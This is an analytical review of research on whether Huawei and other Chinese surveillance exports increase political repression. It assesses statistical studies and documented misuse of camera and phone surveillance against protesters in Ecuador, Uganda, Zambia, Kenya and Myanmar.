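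The cutoff would also class some hybrid democracies as mature democracies. Polity gave Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines scores of 8 or more for 2018, which would put them in the group where imports did not rise with unrest. The score leaves out civil liberties, so police in a country classed as a mature democracy may still face few limits on surveillance.

The data end in 2021, and more than half of the deals date from 2018 or later, so the market was still growing quickly at that point. The Institute of Development Studies' 2026 survey is more recent, but all 11 countries in it had bought systems, so it cannot be used to compare buyers with non-buyers.

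Governments may also import surveillance AI for reasons other than unrest. Brookings links adoption to crime and to a country's strategic importance to China. The country effects in Beraja and colleagues' analysis account for lasting differences in crime between countries, but not for a sudden crime wave, which might also raise their count of violent events.

Local officials, rather than national governments, often buy these systems. Brookings notes that mayors, provincial governors and local public safety chiefs make many of the initial decisions, and that some need results before the next election. A national count of protests therefore does little to explain why one of these officials bought cameras.

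## Does repression rise after the technology arrives?

Internet repression appears to rise in autocracies after they receive technology from Huawei. Democracies show no consistent change, but the estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out more monitoring of social media. Most of this evidence concerns telecoms equipment, so it is only weak evidence about street cameras.

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, the political scientists Carter and Carter (2025) try to estimate what the technology itself causes. Beraja and colleagues had instead treated imports and worsening elections as two results of the same push for control. Carter and Carter use AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total.

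Indonesia received $391 million, far more than any other country. Of this, $300 million was a 2009 credit for its state-owned telephone company. The median transfer was $1.2 million, slightly more than the value of the surveillance equipment that Kampala, Uganda's capital, was due to receive in 2014.

Recipients tended to be poorer and more populous than other countries, and to receive more Chinese aid. After accounting for such differences, Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive transfers. But simply comparing recipients with other countries would still mix the effect of the technology with the effects of poverty, population and ties to China.

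### How synthetic control works

Synthetic control estimates what would have happened to a buyer if it had not bought. Carter and Carter use a generalized version, which models a country's repression score in a given year as:

score = β × treated + δ × controls + λᵢ × fₜ + error

"Treated" is 0 until a country receives a transfer above a set value, and 1 from that year on. The coefficient β, which can differ between countries and years, is the effect of the transfer. The controls include protests, state repression, coups, presidential elections, income and access to electricity. The term fₜ stands for unmeasured influences on many countries in year t, such as the spread of smartphones, and λᵢ is how strongly country i responds to them.

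The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the common influences, fₜ, from countries that never received a transfer.
2. Estimate each recipient's response, λᵢ, from its scores before the transfer. Carter and Carter require at least five years of these.
3. Predict the recipient's later scores without the transfer, and subtract the predictions from the actual scores. The average difference is the estimated effect.

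Suppose repression scores rise by 0.1 points a year in countries that never buy the technology, and by 0.2 in a country that is about to buy it. The buyer responds twice as strongly to whatever is driving the rise. After the purchase, scores in the other countries rise by 0.3 points a year. The method therefore predicts that the buyer's score would have risen by 0.6 points a year without the purchase, from 1.4 to 2.6 in two years. If its actual score is then 3.0, the estimated effect of the purchase is 0.4 points.

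A difference-in-differences comparison, the method used in the crime studies, would instead put the effect at 1.0, the buyer's rise of 1.6 minus the other countries' rise of 0.6. This subtraction assumes that all the countries would have followed the same trend without the technology.

Carter and Carter use a variant called matrix completion. It treats the scores recipients would have had without a transfer as missing cells in a table of countries and years, then fills them in from patterns in the rest of the table, including the recipients' own earlier years.

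None of this separates the effect of buying the technology from the effect of another change in the same country at the same time. If a new president signs a contract with Huawei and begins arresting bloggers in the same year, the estimated effect of the contract will include those arrests unless the controls capture the change in the president's intentions.

### Results in autocracies and democracies

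The outcomes are four V-Dem ratings, each based on country experts' answers to one question. Carter and Carter reverse the scales so that higher scores mean more repression. They repeat the analysis for transfers of at least $250,000, $500,000, $1 million, $5 million and $10 million. Forty countries reached the lowest threshold and 19 reached the highest. The table shows the results for $1 million, with standard errors in brackets.

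| Outcome | What the experts rate | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | How often the government blocks political information by blocking websites | +0.399 (0.093) | +0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | How often it shuts down domestic access | +0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | How comprehensively it watches political content | +0.395 (0.165) | +0.203 (0.135) |
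| Arrests for online content | How likely it is to arrest people for critical political posts | +0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

In autocracies, all four outcomes get worse, and each estimate is more than twice its standard error. Larger transfers are generally followed by larger increases. For filtering, the estimate grows from 0.279 at the lowest threshold to 0.481 at the highest. This pattern would be expected if the technology had an effect, but the countries that received large transfers may also differ from the rest in other ways.

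Carter and Carter put the rises in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 percent of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and the rise in arrests at about 10 percent. Their range is somewhat generous for filtering, where the gap is 2.22 points and the estimates run from 13 percent of it at the lowest threshold to 22 percent at the highest. The effects grow with time, and ten years after a transfer the rise in shutdowns reaches about 35 percent of the gap.

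In democracies, filtering rises slightly at some thresholds. Shutdowns and arrests seem to fall, but those declines could be due to chance. Carter and Carter conclude there is "no clear or consistent" effect, and describe the changes as equal to just 3 percent of the gap.

That is about right for filtering but not for monitoring. The monitoring estimate for democracies is half that for autocracies, or roughly a tenth of the gap. Its margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of 0.47, which is more than the estimated rise in autocracies. The difference between the two groups is clear for filtering and shutdowns, but for monitoring it could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives democracies little reassurance about surveillance, as opposed to censorship.

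An Africa-only working paper with the same title, by Carter and Carter (2022), found that human rights abuses may have fallen slightly in democracies after Huawei transfers, but the result varied between statistical models. African democracies had received little of the technology. Autocracies received 81 percent of the transfers to the continent, and each of the top two recipients got more than all of Africa's democracies combined.

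### How solid are the results for autocracies?

The rise in shutdowns is the most reliable result and the rise in monitoring the least reliable. Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the analysis with a form of difference-in-differences that allows for purchases in different years. Filtering, shutdowns and arrests still rise in autocracies, but monitoring does not. The monitoring estimate is 0.041 (standard error 0.064) at the $1 million threshold and slightly negative at some others. Carter and Carter consider this method less suitable for their data and call the results "substantively unchanged", but that description fits only filtering, shutdowns and arrests.

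They also ran a placebo test. They hid some of the years before each transfer, predicted the scores for those years, and found no significant difference from the actual scores. A significant gap would have suggested that recipients were already becoming more repressive than predicted.

However, a small sample can easily miss a gap. The appendix also reports an equivalence test. In its standard form, this test assumes that a meaningful gap exists, and a low p-value is evidence against that assumption. The four p-values range from 0.16 to 0.33, so the data do not rule out a meaningful gap, although the appendix presents the high values as a success.

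Another possible problem is that V-Dem's scores are judgements. Experts who hear that Huawei is building a country's network may assume that the government has begun to spy on its citizens. Carter and Carter reply that other signs of Chinese influence should then raise the scores too. They tested development aid, weapons and official finance, and report no evidence that these do.

The paper's own estimates weaken this reply. Five of the 24 are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about one, and three of those five concern monitoring. In autocracies, for example, monitoring rises by 0.309 after large amounts of Chinese official finance, not much less than after Huawei transfers. Some of that finance may have paid for Huawei projects, which would explain part of the similarity. Alternatively, the experts may be reacting to China's presence, or governments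 close to China may be increasing surveillance for other reasons.

Carter and Carter also replaced V-Dem's scores with Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom. In autocracies, the overall rating fell by three to four points after Huawei transfers. In democracies, it rose by 1.8 points after transfers of at least $500,000 but fell by 3.2 points when the threshold was $250,000. Most of the models for democracies used only one year of data from before the transfer, which is far too little to show how a country normally changes. Like V-Dem's scores, Freedom House's ratings are judgements, so they could share the same bias.

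A government can't filter an internet that hardly anyone uses, so general internet growth alone might increase repression. Carter and Carter answer this objection more convincingly. They found no significant rise in any of the four outcomes in countries with above-median internet use, broadband subscriptions or telephone lines.

Secret contracts are another source of error. If AidData missed a Huawei project, the recipient may be in the comparison group, and a rise in repression there would make the estimated effect too small. Carter and Carter therefore call their estimates lower bounds. That is reasonable for this error, but the estimates could still be too high if governments bought the technology because they already planned to become more repressive. Missing contracts could also hide an effect in democracies.

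### What does this say about street cameras?

Communications projects account for 90 percent of the money, and energy projects for most of the rest. Some of the communications projects include cameras, but many are telephone and internet networks. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's networks generally contain equipment that inspects internet traffic and can monitor users or block websites. A government could use such a network to filter the internet, which it could not do with street cameras.

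All four outcomes concern the internet. None measures whether police identified people at a rally, followed an opposition politician's car or searched old footage to find a journalist. A safe city system could help police do all of this without changing any of the scores, and the scores could rise in a country whose cameras never worked.

Huawei's contracts are mostly secret, so Carter and Carter use each transfer's price as a rough guide to its sophistication. They think safe city projects are "almost certainly" more likely to help repression than computer training for students, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They could not estimate a separate effect for cameras, and their model does not distinguish a $10 million telephone network from a $10 million face recognition system.

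The comparison group has a similar weakness, because it consists of countries with no recorded transfers from Huawei, some of which may have bought from ZTE, Thales or another company. If a Thales command centre has the same effect as a Huawei one, comparing a country that bought from Thales with one that bought from Huawei will show no effect. The data also stop in 2017, before China Eximbank lent money for Mauritius's system and before Uganda borrowed for its national one.

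### Hybrid democracies fall between the studies

Carter and Carter divide countries at 0.42 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The cutoff comes from *Better Regime Cutoffs for Continuous Democracy Measures* (Kasuya and Mori 2019), which looked for the value that best reproduced a widely used classification of countries as democracies or non-democracies. A cutoff of 0.42 matched that classification in 92.8 percent of cases, compared with 91.2 percent for V-Dem's own cutoff of 0.5.

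Beraja and colleagues' cutoff of 7 on the Polity scale is much higher. The table shows how the two studies would classify three invented countries, each of which could be a hybrid democracy.

| Country | V-Dem score | Polity score | Carter and Carter | Beraja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 3 | Autocracy | Autocracy or weak democracy |
| B | 0.46 | 5 | Democracy | Autocracy or weak democracy |
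| C | 0.55 | 8 | Democracy | Mature democracy |

The two findings cover different groups of countries, so together they do not show that unrest leads weak democracies to buy the technology and that the purchases then make them more repressive. Beraja and colleagues' result on unrest would cover Country B, but Carter and Carter's result on rising repression would not. Country A would be in the group with rising repression, along with dictatorships that hold no elections. Both studies would include Country C in the same average as Canada and France.

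Kasuya and Mori use the Philippines to show how the choice of cutoff can change a country's classification. The country counts as an autocracy from 2005 to 2008 with a cutoff of 0.5, but as a democracy throughout those years with a cutoff of 0.42. They advise researchers to avoid such cutoffs unless necessary.

The appendix shows Carter and Carter's results with the line drawn in different places. The table gives the estimated rise in social media monitoring after a transfer of at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets.

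| V-Dem cutoff | Countries below it | Countries at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.210 (0.069) | 0.394 (0.188) |
| 0.42 | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| 0.5 | 0.394 (0.178) | 0.227 (0.169) |
| 0.6 | 0.346 (0.164) | 0.191 (0.200) |

When the cutoff for counting a country as a democracy falls from 0.42 to 0.33, the estimated rise in monitoring almost doubles for democracies and becomes statistically significant, while it almost halves for autocracies. The countries scoring between 0.33 and 0.42, which switch groups, probably had unusually large rises in monitoring. The monitoring results therefore depend on the cutoff, although Carter and Carter call the results with the lower cutoff "substantively identical".

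This is the best hint in either study about hybrid democracies, since several of them are near these cutoffs, but it is only a hint because the comparison groups also change when the cutoff moves and the margins of error overlap. The appendix also lists the same number of observations for every cutoff, which can't be right if countries changed groups. A direct test would estimate the effect separately for countries between, say, 0.33 and 0.6, but that range may include too few recipients.

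### Do strong institutions reduce the risk?

Carter and Carter also ask whether the effect of Huawei transfers within democracies depends on five things: freedom of association, the rule of law, the legislature's power over the executive, fair elections and freedom from harassment for journalists. They return to difference-in-differences for this, because their main method does not allow the effect to vary with another factor. They add one term to the model:

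score = β × treated + κ × (treated × institution) + controls + error

A negative κ means that transfers do less harm where the institution is stronger. For social media monitoring and the rule of law, β is 1.426 and κ is −1.780. The estimated effect is therefore a rise of 0.54 at a rule of law score of 0.5 (1.426 − 1.780 × 0.5) and a fall of 0.18 at a score of 0.9. This calculation ignores the effects of earlier years, which the full model includes.

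Carter and Carter conclude that an active civil society, the rule of law and free media offer the strongest protection. Countries with strong legislatures also tend to have less monitoring and fewer shutdowns after transfers. Fair elections show no clear effect on either, so an election that can remove the government may do little by itself to restrain surveillance between votes.

These results are exploratory. Democracies with good courts usually also have free newspapers and active civic groups, and the models test each institution separately. The results therefore don't show whether a government that can make only one reform should strengthen its courts or its press. Carter and Carter say identifying the most important institution is beyond the scope of their article.

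Some measures of institutions also overlap with the measures of outcomes. V-Dem's measure of harassment covers journalists whom the government arrests for their work, some of whom will have published it online, so a government that starts jailing online critics could worsen both scores. Part of the apparent protection may only reflect that governments that leave journalists alone also arrest fewer people for their posts.

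*Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary by Stanford University's democracy research centre, states that weak democracies are unlikely to use Huawei technology to block websites or make arrests, and are likely to rely on shutdowns and media monitoring instead. The appendix does not support such a sharp distinction. In the rule of law model, the estimated effect for the weakest democracies is almost the same for filtering as for shutdowns. The summary also discusses India as an important case, but India's frequent shutdowns are not evidence that Huawei made them possible.

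### Do people protest less?

If surveillance frightens people away from rallies, protests should become rarer or smaller after a system arrives. Carter and Carter counted protests for a different reason, to test whether better communications might help people organise and so provoke repression. They found no significant change in the number of protests. At the $1 million threshold, they estimate 0.9 fewer protests in autocracies and 1.6 fewer in democracies, but each standard error is almost as large as the estimate or larger. The data are therefore compatible with some deterrence, none, or a small rise in protests.

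*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, disputes the idea that China exports repression. It combines trade data, a list of Chinese technology projects and news reports of unrest, and finds only limited evidence that unrest falls after countries import Chinese surveillance products. Protests may increase in the short term. The thesis argues that buyers have relatively harmless motives and that China mainly wants closer relations with them.

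Governments may buy cameras when they expect trouble, so a short-term increase in protests does not show that the cameras provoked them. Trade data are also a crude measure of police surveillance, because shops and police forces can import the same cameras. But the thesis is still a good reason not to assume that purchases reduce protest.

The most detailed evidence on cameras and protest comes from China, a closed autocracy. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations. It then compared the cameras with the locations of 136,330 protests and with each city's purchases of face recognition.

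Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, but some appear to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. Cities with more face recognition capacity had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. The proposed explanation is that cameras make people avoid particular streets, while face recognition lets the authorities find organisers and stop them before a protest grows.

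The evidence on crime is nearly the reverse. Ordinary cameras reduced nearby crime in Medellín, while researchers in São Paulo found no measurable benefit from face recognition. Both patterns could be true. A visible camera may deter a thief, while a committed protester can hold the same rally a few streets away, but an organiser has a harder time escaping police who can name them.

Still, the Chinese result is a correlation. Cities that buy more face recognition may also have more police, more informers or stricter officials. The same police practices could work less well elsewhere, because stopping organisers in advance requires officers who can detain or threaten people before they have done anything. In a hybrid democracy, a court might release the detainees or a newspaper might publicise the arrests. If police do use face recognition to stop organisers in advance, limits on watchlists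 and on what police may do with a match would protect protest more than a limit on the number of cameras.

### What would isolate the effect of a safe city system?

A better study would compare cities or districts within one hybrid democracy, which share the same president, constitution and national internet. Some would receive the system early and others late, in an order unrelated to crime or politics. Ideally a lottery would set the order, and Medellín's rollout came close to one.

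The study would also need to separate the effects of the package's parts. Some districts could have ordinary cameras, others cameras with face recognition, and others no cameras for now. Failed projects, such as Uganda's 446 unconnected cameras, may offer a similar comparison by accident. If protesters avoided connected and unconnected cameras equally, the visible equipment would be deterring them. If police found more activists only near the connected cameras, the footage would be the more likely cause.

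Contract dates are a poor measure of when surveillance begins. Researchers would need to know when each camera started working, when police switched on recognition software, and who was on the watchlist. Street-view images can help locate cameras without the government's cooperation, but detection software misses many of them. The model in *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) detected 63 percent of the cameras in its test images, so the researchers had to adjust their counts upwards. Researchers also cannot tell from the images whether a camera works or is connected to recognition software.

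Researchers should record the size and location of protests, arrests of activists, and how police identified each person they arrested. Access logs could show searches for journalists or politicians who were not suspects. Researchers could also use anonymous surveys to ask people whether they had stayed away from a meeting because of cameras, which would help account for protests that never took place.

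Such a study would have to be large. If 20 cities received the system while 20 waited, and each would normally have about 10 protests a year with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be √(6²/20 + 6²/20), or about 1.9 protests. A fall of 2 protests a year, a fifth of the total, would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. A simple one-year comparison would need about 280 cities to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Using districts instead of cities and collecting several years of earlier data would make the fall easier to detect.

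Even a study that compares districts with and without cameras could miss harm that spreads beyond the districts that have them. If police use one district's system to find the leader of a national movement, protests may decline in every district, and the comparison would show no difference. Researchers would therefore also need to investigate individual cases in which police used the system against government critics.

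## Where have these systems been used against opponents and protesters?

The clearest case is Ecuador, where reporters saw intelligence agents watching video from cameras the government had installed to deal with crime and emergencies. Kenyan police told parliament they had used camera footage to pursue people involved in the 2024 protests, although they more likely found particular activists through phone records. In most other countries, the published claims are about phones and private messages, or do not explain how police identified anyone.

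The use of these systems against opponents and protesters is hard to prove. In her foreword to Roberts and Mare's *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (2025), Jane Duncan, who studies the oversight of intelligence agencies, points out that surveillance causes less visible violence than conventional weapons do. Investigators can match a bullet to a gun, but people seized in the street by plainclothes officers rarely learn how the officers found them.

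### Ecuador's emergency cameras

Ecuador's government promoted ECU-911 as a way to reduce murders and small-scale drug dealing, according to *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*, a digest from Mexico's national university (UNAM). Ecuador Times reports that about 3,000 operators worked in the system's 16 centres. Staff of Senain, the national intelligence agency, also had access to the centres and reviewed the video.

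In April 2019 The New York Times confirmed this access, partly by accident. Tech News Updates Daily's *The NYT investigates China’s surveillance-state exports* (2019) recounts that a Times reporter, during an interview in an unmarked Senain bunker, adjusted what he thought was a dimmer switch. A frosted window turned clear and revealed agents monitoring the police video feeds.

This is unusually good evidence because the reporters saw the agents at work instead of relying on a leak or a victim's guess. It shows that the agency could watch the cameras and did so at least once, but not whom the agents were watching.

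The main witness for the claim that Ecuador used ECU-911 against opponents is Mario Pazmiño, a former head of army intelligence. He described a "direct collaboration" between ECU-911, Senain and those who monitor or persecute political and social figures. Pazmiño knew how Ecuadorian intelligence worked, but he was a critic of the government he accused. His account doesn't establish that agents followed him and others through the cameras rather than in person.

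President Lenín Moreno, who succeeded Rafael Correa in 2017, said his government no longer did such things. His interior minister, María Paula Romo, said the authorities used access to people's information only for security purposes, according to a 2022 article by Flores for Global Voices. In her answer, Romo did not deny that intelligence agents could see the video, and a government watching an opponent would also cite security as its reason. The agency still had access when the newspaper's report appeared, almost two years after Moreno took office.

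TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019) adds that the system had too few cameras and staff to work well. The shortage seriously weakens efforts to stop robberies, which can happen on any street, but matters much less to an agency that wants to watch one person's front door.

Ecuador's government had other ways to watch people besides cameras. ECU-911 could track mobile phones, according to UNAM. Freedom House describes leaked documents that exposed illegal spying on politicians, journalists and activists, and cyberattacks on news sites that had written about the intelligence agency's dealings with a spyware company. So if agents knew where a particular critic had been, they may have learned it without the cameras.

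Ecuador kept using the system after the revelations. Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola had already bought similar ones. Technical failure has probably limited the surveillance in Ecuador more than any reform. Autonomía Digital reports that from 2022 more than 17 percent of the cameras stopped working and the servers approached their storage limits. US sanctions complicated repairs by CEIEC, which also raised its maintenance prices. Outside auditors cannot inspect the software, so Ecuadorians cannot independently check whether the intelligence agency has lost its access. A 2026 resolution introduced rules on face recognition and data retention.

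### Uganda and Zambia: the allegations about phones

In August 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped intelligence officials in at least two African countries, Uganda and Zambia, spy on political opponents. BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019) relayed the report the same week.

The Ugandan target was Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. Security officials told the newspaper that they had asked Huawei engineers for help after failing to get into his encrypted messages. Once they could read the messages, they stopped planned rallies and arrested Wine and many of his supporters. In Zambia, Huawei employees allegedly helped the authorities get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who had criticised the president, and police then located and arrested the bloggers.

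Huawei denied the allegations. The newspaper did not find that Huawei's executives in China knew of the work, or that any special feature of the company's equipment made it possible. However, a spokesman for Zambia's ruling party told the newspaper that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei to track down people who spread false news. The party was voted out of power in 2021.

Neither account involves a street camera, but a safe city contract may have helped indirectly. Such a contract can place a supplier's engineers inside police headquarters, where officers can ask them for help with other tasks that an audit of the cameras alone would miss.

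Later writing often confuses camera surveillance with phone hacking. Flinders University's *The Peril of Smart Cities for Queer Rights in Africa* claims that Uganda's government used Kampala's camera system "to hack the communications of opposition leaders", but street cameras cannot open encrypted chats. The distinction matters because the two kinds of surveillance need different safeguards. Requiring a warrant to break into a phone might have protected Wine's messages, but strict limits on watchlists would not have.

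### Uganda: the allegations about cameras

In 2019 Ugandan police said that their new Huawei system included face recognition and that installation around the capital was about 85 percent complete, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. Ingrid Turinawe, an opposition leader, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". Opposition leaders also said that law enforcement agencies were too corrupt and overburdened to identify criminals from the footage, but they feared that police would use it against demonstrators before the 2021 election.

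Protests broke out in November 2020 after police arrested Wine during his presidential campaign. Quartz, a US news site, reported that month that the police were using Huawei's face recognition to find people who had taken part. This claim is about a specific event, so it is stronger evidence than the earlier fears. The report does not establish whether software matched the faces or officers recognised them on the video, or whether the people they found had attacked someone or had only marched.

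More recent sources repeat the accusation in general terms. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, cites a report that smart city projects are used to spy on particular individuals with little or no oversight. Before the 2026 election, Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda’s expanding digital surveillance* relayed a warning that such systems functioned as mass surveillance. Bulelani Jili, a researcher quoted by iAfrica, speaks more cautiously of "concerns" about the use of face recognition to monitor Ugandan activists. These claims are plausible given how the Ugandan government treats its opponents, but repeating them doesn't strengthen the evidence, since several may rest on the same few incidents.

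### Kenya: what the cameras contributed

The most detailed evidence comes from Kenya. In June 2024, young people protested against a bill to raise taxes, and on 25 June a crowd broke into parliament. President William Ruto withdrew the bill the next day, but for months afterwards plainclothes officers seized people they believed to be protest leaders. More protests followed in 2025. Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) estimates that the two waves led to at least 128 deaths, 3,000 arrests and 83 enforced disappearances, in which state agents detain someone and refuse to acknowledge it.

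Human Rights Watch researchers interviewed 75 people in Nairobi for *Security Forces Abducted, Killed Protesters* (2024), including former detainees, relatives, parliamentary staff and police officers. A 32-year-old man who had protested at parliament said police showed him pictures from the building's cameras, which they had used to track him and others.

The police have confirmed much of this anonymous account, which would be weak evidence by itself. Wambui reports in *How police used CCTV footage to arrest people involved in June protests* that the police told a parliamentary committee they had arrested at least 1,552 protesters and were pursuing others whom cameras had recorded committing offences. They said this pursuit had led to "propaganda" about abductions.

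Police chief Douglas Kanja denied that his officers had abducted anyone. Police records listed 57 abducted or missing people. Of these, 22 had turned up alive, six were dead and 28 were still missing, which adds up to 56 rather than 57.

The evidence therefore shows that police used footage, but not all of this use was misuse. Some people had looted shops or damaged parliament, and police may legitimately use video to find them. Human Rights Watch says police also used the footage to track down innocent protesters. The police concede that they arrested some people whom they later found innocent and released.

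It is less clear whether the footage came from Kenya's safe city system. Safaricom told Amnesty International that the government had hired it in 2014 to build the network in Nairobi and Mombasa. The network has 1,899 surveillance cameras and 281 number-plate cameras at 664 sites, according to Nyarangi (2025) in *Nairobi and Mombasa street cameras in good condition, Murkomen says*. Parliament's cameras may be separate from this network. Detectives published footage of looting in central Nairobi in July 2024, according to Nairobi News' *DCI asks public to help in tracing looters during Nairobi protests*. Some of that footage could have come from shops.

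### Did software recognise the protesters?

Amnesty International (2025) describes central Nairobi, where the city's major protests take place, as densely covered by face recognition cameras. Biometric Update's *Kenyan police launch facial recognition on urban CCTV network* (2018) gives some support for this, reporting that the police had added the technology to their road cameras and that it would alert officers when it identified a suspect.

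But in June 2026 the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, said that Kenya had no database of citizens' faces to compare with camera images, according to Nairobi Leo's *Murkomen reveals govt plan to install facial recognition cameras in select towns*. Olage (2026) reports in *Kenya to Link National ID Database with CCTV Cameras* that investigators go through footage by hand and circulate pictures of suspects to the public. The detectives' appeal in July 2024 fits this description, since they would have needed the public's help less if software could identify the people in the video.

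The two accounts do not necessarily conflict. A system can raise alerts for a short watchlist of known suspects without a database of the whole population, but such a system would do little to identify first-time protesters, whose faces would not be on the list. The 2018 system may also have worked badly or fallen out of use.

Murkomen was arguing for a new system, which gave him a reason to emphasise the old one's weaknesses. The government plans to spend up to 25 billion shillings, about $190 million, on cameras in six cities and to connect them to the national identity register. Nairobi is due to get them first, within six months of procurement. If the plan goes ahead, police will be able to identify people at a protest from their faces without asking the public for help.

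### Kenya: phones, posts and a letter to the police

A camera can show that someone attended a protest, but not where to find them three weeks later. To seize people at home or on a bus, officers need an address or a current location, which a mobile phone can provide. The network records which masts a phone connects to, and triangulation uses several masts to estimate the phone's position. Call records also contain the serial numbers of the SIM card and the handset, according to The Standard's *Ndiang'ui's case exposes unlawful tracking of citizens by police*, so changing the SIM card alone may not hide someone.

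Nation's October 2024 investigation, *How Kenyan police use mobile phones to track, capture suspects*, found that police could easily get Safaricom customers' call and location records without the court order the law requires. A team of police officers at the company's headquarters handled the requests. One paramilitary officer said his unit used the network to find a suspect's general area, then a portable sensor to get within about 10 metres.

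Safaricom replied that it released call records to the police only when a court order required it. A year later, its lawyers told Amnesty International, in slightly different terms, that the company shared data only with "appropriate legal instruments" or in other circumstances that the law permits. They also said its systems were not designed to track a subscriber's live location. That could be literally true even if police can check every few minutes which mast a phone last used, which would serve much the same purpose.

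The best evidence comes from the trial of David Mokaya, a student whom police accused of publishing false information about President Ruto in November 2024. Under questioning by Mokaya's lawyer, an officer admitted that police had traced and triangulated calls in the case without a court order, and said he had not known that one was necessary. This establishes unlawful phone tracking of a government critic in one case, but not that the men who abducted other activists used the same method.

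Many activists believe surveillance has been used against opponents and protesters. Bernard Kavuli, who disappeared for more than two weeks, said in an affidavit that he received suspicious calls shortly before his abduction. His captors may have made the calls to generate location data. Other abductees said their captors showed them screenshots of private calls, according to Etyang (2025), in *Tech-facilitated violence increased during Gen Z protests*.

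Police also had simpler ways to identify organisers. Bob Njagi and Aslam Longton had given the police their names in a signed letter notifying them, as Kenyan law requires, of a protest planned for 20 August 2024. The day before the protest, armed men in plain clothes abducted both of them, along with Longton's brother, and held them for 32 days.

Other activists identified themselves through what they posted online. Kenyans.co.ke's *DCI Arrests Three Accused of Inciting Violence in June 25 Protests* reports that in June 2025 detectives arrested three people and accused them of inciting violence through social media. It quotes the detectives as calling this an "intelligence-led operation", which could refer to an informer, a phone record or a detective reading posts. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, an independent group, called the charges trumped up, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *DCI Under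 Fire Over 3 June 25 Arrests*.

Police could use a detainee's phone to find more people. Several activists told Amnesty International that officers had used threats or violence to make them unlock their phones. In May 2025, someone installed a commercial spyware program, FlexiSpy, on two filmmakers' phones while the men were in police custody, according to a forensic analysis by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group.

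The role of informers is the hardest to assess. Interrogators repeatedly asked detainees who was leading and funding the protests, so detainees may have given them names under torture. Some protesters noticed the same strangers following them for weeks. The evidence doesn't show what share of people police found through each method, but it does show that police did not always rely mainly on the camera network.

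### When victims needed the footage

The state-funded Kenya National Commission on Human Rights asked parliament for footage from its cameras to help investigate killings during the protests. Three senior commission staff members told Human Rights Watch that parliamentary authorities replied that the cameras had malfunctioned.

This is hard to reconcile with the protester's statement that police had shown him pictures from those cameras. Human Rights Watch also based its account of the shootings partly on interviews with people who had viewed camera recordings from that day. Some cameras may have failed while others worked. But if usable footage existed, the police could use it against protesters, but investigators looking into the police could not.

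Phone records raise a similar problem. When Trevor Ndwiga, a terrorism suspect on bail, disappeared in 2021, a court received two sets of records for his phone covering the same period. One placed him on the way to the Somali border and the other in Nairobi. Nation points out that police officers handle requests for phone records even when the accused are other police officers.

The abductors also drove unmarked cars and repeatedly changed the number plates. Nairobi's plate readers could have recorded those cars, but the records would have helped little without the real registrations. Abductions have continued since then, according to *Activists still being abducted in Kenya* (Maringa, 2026).

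### How the IDS findings were established

The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) is now the most widely cited source on misuse. According to Biometric Update, it found that governments often used the systems to monitor political opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters. Its researchers drew on their experience of their own countries. Local experts can notice things that outsiders miss, such as why a camera stands outside a particular building, but their expertise does not replace a record of who used the systems to search for whom.

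The strength of the claims also depends on who presents them. According to the press release that Inter Press Service carried, government critics in Zimbabwe "fear" that the authorities use face recognition to target them. The report's co-editor, Wairagala Wakabi, told CIVICUS as fact that Uganda and Zimbabwe use it to identify and monitor activists, even after protests have ended. The critics' fear may be well founded, and it is evidence of how the system affects people, but it does not establish that the police used it. Neither text names a Zimbabwean whom police identified through face recognition.

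The press release presents it as a research finding that cameras in Mozambique were placed in areas where the opposition is concentrated, but Wakabi says only that this has "reportedly" happened and that it suggests targeting.

Even if the cameras are placed exactly as described, the reason could be that opposition parties often do best in cities, which also have more traffic, more street crime and better electricity supplies. Suppose 70 percent of a country's cameras are in opposition districts. This looks like political targeting if those districts have 30 percent of the street crime, but not if they have 70 percent. A fair test would compare opposition and pro-government districts with similar crime rates and populations. Planning documents that explained the choice of sites would be even better evidence.

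The report's finding that the scale of surveillance exceeds the security threat has the same limitation. Zambia and Senegal spent heavily although neither faces much terrorism, which is a good reason to question the official justification. But a government can overspend on cameras because of a cheap loan or a persuasive salesman, without intending to watch its opponents.

### Myanmar's inherited cameras

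Myanmar's authorities switched on a safe city system with 335 Huawei cameras in Naypyidaw in December 2020, while Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government was still in office. When the army seized power on 1 February 2021, it also took control of the police and their cameras, without needing a new contract, a loan or parliament's approval.

Reuters reported in 2022 that the authorities had begun camera projects in at least five cities since the coup, in addition to five where the elected government had installed or planned cameras. These reports document that the authorities took over existing systems and added new ones, but they do not show how often the cameras led soldiers to a protester. The army could also find protesters through informers, checkpoints, social media and searches of people's phones in the street.

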